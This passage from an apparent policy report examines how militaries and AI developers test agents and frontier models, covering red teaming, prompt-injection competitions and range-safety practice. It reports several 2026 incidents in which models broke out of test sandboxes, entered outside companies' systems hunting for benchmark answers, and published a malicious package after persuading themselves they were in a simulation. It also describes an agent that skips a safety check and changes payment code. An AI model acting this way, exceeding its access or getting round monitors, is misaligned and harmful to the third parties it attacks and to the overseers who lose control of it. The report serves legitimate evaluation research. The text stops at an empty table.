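The first assumption fails in a scenario where an agent that allocates forces makes two proposals. One would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who samples one case from that class might examine only the harmless one.

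In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences and the sensors' observations without marking which is which. Memory that did not exist during the test now affects the agent's behaviour, but nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested system but remove the reason for having the agent.

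An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may be responding sensibly to new intelligence or may have misunderstood what the commander wanted, and its output can look the same in both cases. A tester would need to know why the agent made the change, but agents' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough to establish this.

Richard and colleagues describe confidence in a system as a case with three parts: a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Here the claim may be clear and the evidence accurate, but the argument is weaker because the testers have less reason to think the fielded agent will behave like the one they tested. A program could complete all the required tests and still have little basis for trusting the agent.

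The researchers based their case on logic and documents and ran no experiments. Most of the literature they reviewed is older than the agents it is supposed to cover. Public documents leave out classified work and describe formal procedures better than the informal methods that experienced testers use. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen experts, found through personal contacts. The study therefore shows where published methods lack a justification for agents, but not how often those methods would give a wrong answer.

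Some of the weaknesses result from design choices. An agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions satisfies several of the assumptions fairly well. Buyers could request one for jobs where predictability matters more than flexibility.

The armed forces also have long experience with human operators, who accumulate memories, interpret orders and behave differently each time. Pilots, for example, have to fly regularly and pass periodic checks to stay certified. The comparison is imperfect because instructors know from experience how human skills fade, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI agents. But it suggests that evaluators should respond to a changing system by testing it again.

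### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims, such as "this agent is reliable for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might support if the necessary methods mature.

One possible claim is that an agent is trustworthy for a defined role in defined conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and testers then sample conditions from the list. This approach is harder to use in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed.

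A second claim is that testers can recognise a bad path to an acceptable result. If the software agent deletes a customer's backup, fixes the bug and then restores the backup, a test that checks only the final code will pass it, so testers need to examine each step. Language models can act as judges here too, but in the first benchmark with expert labels none did well on every type of task. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to find cases for people to examine, not to certify an agent.

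Testers may also be able to claim that an agent cannot take certain actions if a separate program checks every command before it runs and blocks those that break a written rule, such as a ban on deleting a live database without approval. The claim then depends mostly on the checking program, which is much easier to test than the agent. The rule must be precise, so this approach does not work for an instruction like "do what the commander intended".

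When a rule allows some failures, the claim that an agent meets it is statistical, and a series of trials without failures supports that claim only if the agent stays the same throughout.

Another narrow claim is that results vary from run to run by no more than a stated amount. To check it, testers repeat each task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They should report the results for each task, because an average can hide serious instability. For example, two agents might both succeed 80% of the time overall, but one always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while the other succeeds four times out of five at every task. The first agent is much easier to use safely, since its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

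Testers could then try to trace a change in behaviour to its cause by running the agent with and without a particular memory, holding everything else constant. This requires a record of where each memory came from, which few deployed systems keep. Even if someone finds and deletes a false memory, the agent may already have copied its contents into a summary or passed them to another agent.

Richard and colleagues recommend reopening the approval of a team of agents whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes. Testing only the new agent is not enough, because three planning agents might produce supply, strike and surveillance plans that are each sound on their own but all assume the same aircraft will be available.

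The study leaves out claims about human supervision, which would require trials with people. This is a considerable omission because human supervision is the safeguard military authorities mention most often. An officer who approves nearly every recommendation may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the recommendations, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

### Evidence that expires

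If an agent can change without anyone announcing it, its test results should not remain valid indefinitely. Richard and colleagues propose that whoever approves an agent should state when the evidence for it expires and who is responsible for renewing it. The approval could lapse after a change to the agent, a measured change in its behaviour, or a fixed period.

Other industries have versions of this idea. American regulators let medical device makers submit a plan for future software changes and later make the changes it covers without seeking approval for each one. Approval of an AI agent could likewise permit small corrections to its instructions but require a new test before the agent gets access to another database.

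An operator could detect undeclared changes by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically giving it the same tasks as the agent in service. A growing difference between their answers would suggest that accumulated memory had changed the agent in service. The copy would have to use recorded or simulated tools, since otherwise both agents might try to carry out the same order.

A fixed reference of this kind matters because a monitoring system that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow change. For example, if an agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of sessions when it enters service, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points every week, the rate will be 6% after 25 weeks. A monitor set to raise an alarm at an increase of one percentage point will never do so if it compares each week with the previous one, but will raise it in week five if it compares each week with the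 original rate.

Nobody yet knows how large a change should invalidate the evidence, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved question. A check that is sensitive to small changes will often raise false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will produce two or three a year for each behaviour it monitors. An operator who monitors 20 behaviours will face about one a week, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. A sensible compromise is to let an alarm trigger a short automated test, and require a full evaluation only if that test confirms the change.

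### When the parts of a frontier model change

Someone who uses a frontier model as an agent depends on its weights, instructions, tools and memory. Different people change these parts at different times, so the model's version number gives little information about the whole agent.

| Part | Who usually changes it | When | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | With a new or updated model | Repeat capability, behaviour and safeguard tests |
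| Instructions | Developer and customer | On any day | Rerun a standard set of tests automatically |
| Tools and permissions | Customer | When connecting another system | Test the assembled agent, starting with harmful actions the new tool makes possible |
| Memory | The agent itself, and its users | During ordinary work | Compare with a frozen copy, and set a date for renewal |

This could affect the software agent over several months. An evaluator approves it in January. In February the customer connects it to the payment system. In March the developer revises its standing instructions so that it finishes more tasks without asking for help. In May a programmer in a hurry tells it to skip a slow safety check, and the agent stores this as a general preference. In June it changes the payment code without running the check. The weights have not changed since January, and no single change looked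 important enough to justify another evaluation.

Companies' safety frameworks mostly address a different part of the problem. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for example by allowing customers to fine-tune it. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that adjusts for more efficient methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

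Anthropic's six-month limit was in effect an expiry date, and a good choice because elicitation keeps improving. California's transparency law requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to explain how it decides what counts as substantial.

These triggers are designed for dangerous capabilities, which depend mainly on the weights and on what the developer allows. Neither company's list included a customer's new tool or an agent's accumulated memory. Developers often cannot see those changes, and requiring them to retest a model whenever a customer connects another database would be unreasonable. The customer is better placed to retest the assembled agent but needs to know when the developer changes the weights or the instructions. A contract could require notice of these changes and let the customer keep the old version while testing the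 new one.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders US national security agencies to obtain something like this. They must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent silent updates, but the agencies would have to decide whether to approve each new version a vendor offered, and they are under orders to decide quickly.

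### Thirty days to deploy a new model

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It directed the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and security approvals. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of it, though there is less to waive for frontier models because the manual excludes them.

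In NSPM-11, the President added pressure by telling the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and giving them 120 days to revise their buying procedures. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the same 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for AI. Those methods could fill part of the gap in the manual if the government publishes them, but the memorandum calls for publication only where appropriate.

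The requirement to deploy within a month comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, attribute it to the memorandum, which contains no such deadline.

The strategy presents military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its supporters have a reasonable case. A commercial model can be out of date within months, so an ordinary weapons program would be too slow for it. Refusing a new model also leaves troops with an older one that may make more mistakes, or with no model at all. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had never used AI to its full potential. Under the strategy, units should also give feedback within days, and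 early use by real operators can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2026 it raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators who discover a model's faults themselves will stop trusting it and work around it.

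According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Generative AI was thus contributing to decisions about air strikes while the Pentagon's manual on testing AI still excluded it. Other rules applied, including general ones on weapons and security, but none explains how to test whether a language model ranks targets well.

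Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI is leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Adoption has sometimes been slower than the strategy demands. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT to its list of AI tools for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls a long-anticipated move. Approving a new vendor probably takes longer than approving the next model from an existing one, so this delay does not show that the 30-day target is impossible. Security testing also mainly establishes whether a tool protects data, not whether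 its answers are good enough for a staff officer to rely on.

Thirty days is enough for automated tests, which take days. An evaluator with a good set of them can check whether a new model has become worse at anything the old one did well. Thirty days is probably too short for a trial with people, and certainly too short for one that tracks how an agent's memory affects it over several months. Testers could gain time by starting before the public release, as CAISI already does with some models. If developers gave them access 30 days early, they would have 60 days in all.

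The rule's greater weakness is that it sets the same deadline for every use. A model that drafts letters can go into service after a week of automated tests, because the people who sign the letters will catch most of its errors. For a model that ranks targets, the Pentagon could keep using the approved version while testers compare the new one with it, first on past cases and then in exercises. Officers would have a slightly older model for a few months, but they would know its faults.

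## Red teams and live-fire testing

An enemy searches for faults that ordinary users of a system run into only by accident. A fault that appears once in a million ordinary sessions can therefore matter in the first hour of a war. Armed forces have people play the enemy in tests to find such faults beforehand.

### Deciding which enemy to play

Intelligence analysts write a threat report for a major weapon, describing the weapons, tactics and cyber capabilities it will probably face during its service life. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates the reports for the largest programs. Analysts and the program manager also agree on critical intelligence parameters, which are limits on the threats the design can handle, such as the maximum range of an enemy missile. If the enemy builds a missile that exceeds that range, the analysts must warn the program.

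The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing requires testers to use the latest intelligence and tells program managers to concentrate on emerging and projected threats. A contractor could pass a test much more easily if it chose the enemy itself.

In exercises, an opposing force plays the enemy. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment does this full-time at the Army's National Training Center in California, so it usually knows the ground better than the visiting unit. When testers cannot obtain a foreign radar or missile, they use a surrogate, which must be accredited just as a simulation must.

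Before a cyber red team may break into military networks, the National Security Agency must certify its skills and procedures, and US Cyber Command must accredit it to operate on them. Written rules of engagement state which networks the team may attack, which techniques it may not use and when it must stop. A few officials on the defending side know about the test, so they can check whether an alarm comes from the red team or a real intruder.

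### The two cyber assessments

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists six phases of Pentagon cyber testing. The first four take place during development, and the last of these is an adversarial test. The other two, a cooperative assessment and an adversarial one, are part of operational testing. According to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026), a manual that took effect in February 2026 formalised adversarial testing during development.

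In the cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the program office and the system's administrators, who give them network diagrams and accounts. The testers scan the system, inspect its settings and try to exploit the weaknesses they find. They report each vulnerability with the evidence for it and an estimate of how capable an attacker would have to be to exploit it. The program manager then has a chance to fix the vulnerabilities.

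In the adversarial assessment, a unit uses the system to carry out a mission, with its usual cyber defenders on duty, while the red team acts like the enemy described in the threat report. Testers report whether the red team got in, when the defenders noticed, how long they took to restore the system and how the attack affected the mission. If the red team changes fuel orders in a supply system, for example, testers need to find out if the convoy still left on time.

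A red team with two weeks will take the easiest way in and may never look for others, so its attack cannot replace the cooperative search. But the cooperative search gives little evidence of how people will react to an attack. GAO reported in 2018 that a red team had rebooted a weapon system during a test, and the operators did not become suspicious because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

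### Live-fire testing and its extension to AI

Live-fire testers study what happens when an attack gets through. They test components and subsystems first, then the complete, combat-loaded system. Congress required the full-system test after the dispute over the Bradley. If the Secretary waives it, the program must combine tests of parts with accredited simulations and, where appropriate, combat data.

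Test teams don't have the resources to attack everything, so they first work out which functions the mission depends on and which threats could disable them. They update this analysis before each major decision. They then examine how easily an enemy could find and hit the system, which parts would fail, how many users the attack would injure and how soon the unit could resume its mission. They also study whether a crew could escape from a vehicle that can't be saved.

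In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense extends this method to AI by requiring live-fire testing to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. The table applies each attack to the drone that recognises tanks. The last column is only an analogy, because the manual excludes generative AI.

| Attack | Meaning | Effect on the drone | Comparable problem for a frontier model |
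|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with data used to train, validate or test the AI | It learns to overlook one type of tank | Someone plants misleading text where a developer will collect it |
| Evasion | Deceiving the finished system | It labels a tank as a truck | A user gets past the model's safeguards |
| Interrogation | Questioning the system to learn about it | The enemy discovers which views it handles badly | An attacker works out what the safeguards block |
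| Extraction | Stealing the model or its training data | The enemy can practise against a copy | A thief obtains the weights, or private text from the training data |

The table gives extraction its usual meaning in computer security, but the manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which covers ordinary uses of AI as well as attacks. A contractor could therefore meet the requirement with a harmless exercise. The manual also sets no minimum effort for these attacks and leaves the procedure to the Pentagon's general live-fire rules.

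A mechanic can replace a damaged radio, but engineers who discover a poisoned model must find the data that caused the problem, remove it and train the model again. A live-fire test of the drone should therefore measure how long this recovery takes and check whether the unit has an older, clean model to use in the meantime.

### DARPA's trial red team

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the inputs and often had a copy of the model. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. SABER is a 24-month program to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others and try it out on real military vehicles.

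DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes the program's two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four week-long experiments. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to provide a baseline, and adds new ones in the other three.

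The red team may attack sensors, data links, stored training data or the surroundings as well as the model. It gets no passwords, planted back doors or model weights in advance. But DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the system to measure how much that knowledge helps an attacker, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Bastian, an Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected everything around it.

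DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, R, with a formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to half its speed has a P of 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ sum to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters. DARPA expects R to rise 40% above the baseline by the last experiment.

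An attack can score high without doing much harm. With a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.25 each on time and cost, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed at moderate time and cost (0.5 each) scores 2. An attack that takes almost no time or money and has no effect also scores 2. Testers should therefore report P separately, because a commander needs to know how much the vehicle will slow down, regardless of the red team's budget.

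BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques for the program (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026). DARPA appears to have published no exercise results. If the 24 months began around February 2026, the first exercise would run until early 2027.

SABER also exposes a gap at the Pentagon. Bastian wrote in 2025 that no organisation there had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that the teams had no test ground. The military can offer AI developers a long-established method for approving cyber red teams, but it is still working out what an AI red team should be able to do. SABER will not answer that question for frontier models, because it focuses on AI that classifies what sensors detect and leaves out generative AI.

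### Who attacks frontier models

A developer's own red team has the best access. It can attack early versions of a model, examine how the safeguards work and report flaws directly to the engineers who can fix them. Developers also hire outside experts and run automated attacks. But the developer chooses which threats to test and decides when the team has tried hard enough, often with a launch date approaching.

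Government institutes have no product to launch and can consult intelligence agencies. They can also test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the centre found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, easier to hijack than leading American ones.

Public competitions supply far more attackers than a company or institute could employ. CAISI values them because real attackers keep adapting, so a model that withstands a fixed list of known attacks may still be easy to beat. Competitions are unsuitable for the most dangerous subjects, since nobody should offer prizes to the public for getting a model to help with a pathogen.

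*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of the largest red-teaming exercises, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants repeatedly got all 22 models to commit every type of violation. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks, most models violated their policies within ten tries in nearly every case.

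*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with a narrower aim. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read while working, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants defeated Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and Gemini in all of them.

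Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon helped design the scenarios. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the hardest to defeat, but Amazon's were among the more vulnerable, so the results are not good evidence that helping with the design gave a company's models an advantage. Participants also saw the models under random code names. Still, a weapons contractor is not allowed to help set the criteria for its own operational test, and a competition that ranks products would be more convincing if it followed the same rule.

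Government auditors have tried a third approach. In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested four models, which ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) names as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The auditors used the same products as the public and checked that the plans were feasible, so their test was more realistic than most. The 12 hours would be easier to interpret if we knew how long similar people would need without AI.

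### Why success rates mislead

Although the competition's success rates look low, repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds, as in the earlier break-in example. If attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success after eight attempts at a rate of 8.5%, and after 139 at a rate of 0.5%. The second model is clearly harder to defeat, but a determined person could make 139 attempts in an afternoon.

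The rate also depends on who takes part. Suppose skilled attackers succeed in 100 of 10,000 attempts, a rate of 1%. If beginners then make another 10,000 attempts and all fail, the rate falls to 0.5%, although the model has not changed. Dziemian and colleagues warn that effort was uneven and that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The researchers also gave participants more information than most real attackers would have, including the whole conversation before the attack. They therefore caution against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

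A count of successes also treats very different harms alike. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, so that its user might miss it, and this counted as one success. In others, a coding agent could insert a back door into a company's software, which counted the same.

### Borrowing from the adversarial assessment

Military testers avoid that problem by reporting what an attack did to the mission. An evaluator testing the software agent from the earlier example could let its customers' programmers and security staff work as usual while a red team attacks. The evaluator would record what the attacker obtained and how long staff took to notice and repair the damage. One version of the agent might fail 40 times, with staff catching and reversing every failure within an hour. Another might fail twice and give the attacker access to a customer database for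 a week. Most customers would prefer the first version, even though the second is 20 times safer by the usual count.

Like other operational tests, this one suits finished products better than a model on its own. When testing only the model, evaluators could at least grade each successful attack by how serious and how reversible the harm would be.

Both would benefit from threat descriptions written by someone other than the developer. A developer can report that its safeguards withstood red-teaming without saying how strong the attackers were. A government institute could define several levels of attacker, from a beginner with a week and an ordinary subscription to a state agency with specialists and a large budget. A developer would then have to state which level its safeguards withstood and for how many hours. Intelligence agencies could help to describe states and organised criminals,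 but developers have better records of what ordinary users attempt, so the institute would need evidence from both. It could also adopt critical intelligence parameters and require a new test once, for example, beginners can buy tools that only specialists had before.

Accrediting a small number of red teams is a good idea. A certifying body could plant faults in a model, measure how many a candidate team finds, and repeat the test every year with new faults. Approved teams could then work on unreleased models and dangerous subjects under rules of engagement. Several tests in 2026 badly needed such rules, because they reached real systems outside the test. The NSA and Cyber Command already approve cyber red teams and are partners in SABER, according to SIGNAL Media, so they might run accreditation for government work. However, restricting all red-teaming to approved teams would be a mistake,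 because some of the best attackers in a public competition may have no formal qualifications.

Retesting after a fix may be the easiest practice to adopt. The Department of Defense tells programs to leave time to correct faults and verify the corrections before moving on. Programs have not always done so. In one case GAO described in 2018, testers found that a program had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment.

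For a language model, repeating the old attack once is not enough to test a fix. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not work every time, even against the same model. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, and the fix did nothing, there would be only a 3% chance of five failures in a row.

Rerunning old attacks on a new model can exaggerate the improvement, even when the result looks convincing. The researchers reran 2,679 attacks from the competition, and 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, people had developed some of the attacks against the older model, and nobody had yet had a chance to adapt any to the newer one. A proper retest would also give new attackers time to look for ways around the fix.

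### Crowds, copied attacks and misuse

A small certified team can imitate a foreign cyber unit reasonably well, but it is a poor imitation of the crowd that may attack a public model. A tank's threat report can list the few armies likely to fight it, whereas anyone with an internet connection may attack the model, and rare individuals can matter a great deal. In the second competition, one participant contributed all 63 versions of the most widely effective attack, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. A team of ten drawn at random from the 464 participants would have had about a 2% chance of including that person.

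Successful attacks also spread much faster than new weapons do. An army that learns how to pierce a tank's armour still has to build the missiles and bring them within range. An attack on a language model is often text that anyone can copy. It may also work on other companies' models, so when one developer discovers an attack, its competitors may urgently need to know about it. Researchers recorded 44 attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

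This makes publishing results difficult. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, gave the full data to the British and American institutes, and published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on an open model but on no closed one. Unlike a tank's manufacturer, developers can within hours update every copy of a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot update copies whose weights people have already downloaded.

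The comparison is weakest when the model is the attacker's tool. In a cyber assessment, the operators try to keep the system working while the red team tries to stop them. In GAO's covert tests, the adversary was the user, and the model did what the user wanted. The potential victims were people who might never have used the model, so there was no mission to defend and no operator to raise an alarm.

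Lethality testing fits this case better because it measures the harm a weapon does to its target. But lethality testers can fire a real missile at an old tank, while an AI evaluator has to stop at a plan or a safe imitation of the attack and estimate how much of the real one would have succeeded.

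## Safety on the test range

Lethality testers can fire a real missile because they do it on a test range, where safety procedures protect people and property from the test. These procedures don't depend on how good the weapon is. A range safety officer may stop a trial of an excellent missile because the wind would carry debris towards a road.

Evaluators of frontier models learned in 2026 that they need similar protection. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

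### How flight testers limit the danger

Before a US Air Force test flight, the test team writes a hazard analysis. For each serious hazard, the team lists the causes, likely effects, ways to make it less likely, and what the crew should do if it happens anyway. For example, if the engine might fail during slow flight, the team could set a minimum altitude that leaves the pilot time to restart it.

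A safety review board then examines the plan. Its members come from outside the test team, so they have less reason to worry about the team's schedule. They judge how much risk remains, and a riskier test needs approval from a more senior commander.

Once flights begin, the team widens the limits step by step. Michael O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, describes this in a Breaking Defense essay on what AI developers could learn from flight testing. Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which its designers meant it to fly. Testers start in the middle, where they trust the design most. They taxi the aircraft before flying it, and the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights approach the edges of the envelope, and the results determine the limits for ordinary pilots.

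The team also decides beforehand what will stop a flight, such as vibration above a certain level, because people who have waited weeks for a test are tempted to explain away a strange reading.

Somebody must be able to end the test even if the system being tested does not respond to commands. A missile on a range typically carries a flight termination system, which lets an officer on the ground destroy the missile or cut its engine by radio. The system is separate from the missile's guidance computer, so it still works if that computer fails. In DARPA's X-62A, the safety pilots could end the test by switching off the AI and flying the aircraft themselves.

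After a serious accident, investigators from outside the unit collect the wreckage, recordings and witness statements. The Air Force usually holds two separate inquiries. One looks for the cause so that other crews can avoid the same accident, and its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality to encourage them to admit mistakes. The other produces a public account. Commanders may also ground similar aircraft until they know whether those aircraft have the same fault.

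O'Connor recognises that an AI system is harder to test this way. Its envelope has more dimensions than an aircraft's and may keep changing if the system learns. The same input can also produce different outputs, so an AI system may misbehave well inside its limits. O'Connor adds that technology companies tolerate more risk than flight testers, partly because software is quicker to fix than a prototype aircraft and software failures had rarely killed anyone.

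When no operator is in continuous control, designers, developers and testers bear more of the responsibility for safety, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook covers only systems that act physically, such as drones and driverless vehicles. It excludes software agents on computer networks, although they can also do damage without an operator.

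### OpenAI's models leave a sealed environment

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find the limit of their capabilities.

OpenAI ran the models in an isolated environment that could connect only to an internal service for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then looked for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

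OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. The staff who dealt with an outage of the software service in early July did not know how significant the May discovery was. They rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and within days the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day.

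OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents kept trying when a task seemed impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

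OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot". It now monitors reasoning in all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also set clearer rules for who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

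### Anthropic's models were already online

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

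In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

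The evidence for this is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on real systems.

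Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that now monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the task has a solution, and to tell the model which systems it may access. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because if someone has left the connection open, the second sentence would be false and could mislead the model, while the first would still be a clear instruction.

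### Meta, Google and the shared test environment

Irregular also tested models for other companies. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular called this the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. In an incident separate from the Hugging Face one, an OpenAI model also entered an outside site during a test at Irregular.

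Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, which had the same name as a real one. Irregular had not meant to give it internet access. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies, and that it took no information.

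Irregular said it had notified the developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly about seven weeks later, after a newspaper had reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* announced a white paper on running such tests securely.

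Sealing every test environment would not have prevented all the incidents of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. Other evaluators may not have had such incidents. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its tests.

### One incident against the range safety steps

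Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of its four. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository that programmers worldwide use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself it was in a simulation.

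The table applies each range safety step to this incident. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Step | What it would have meant here | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
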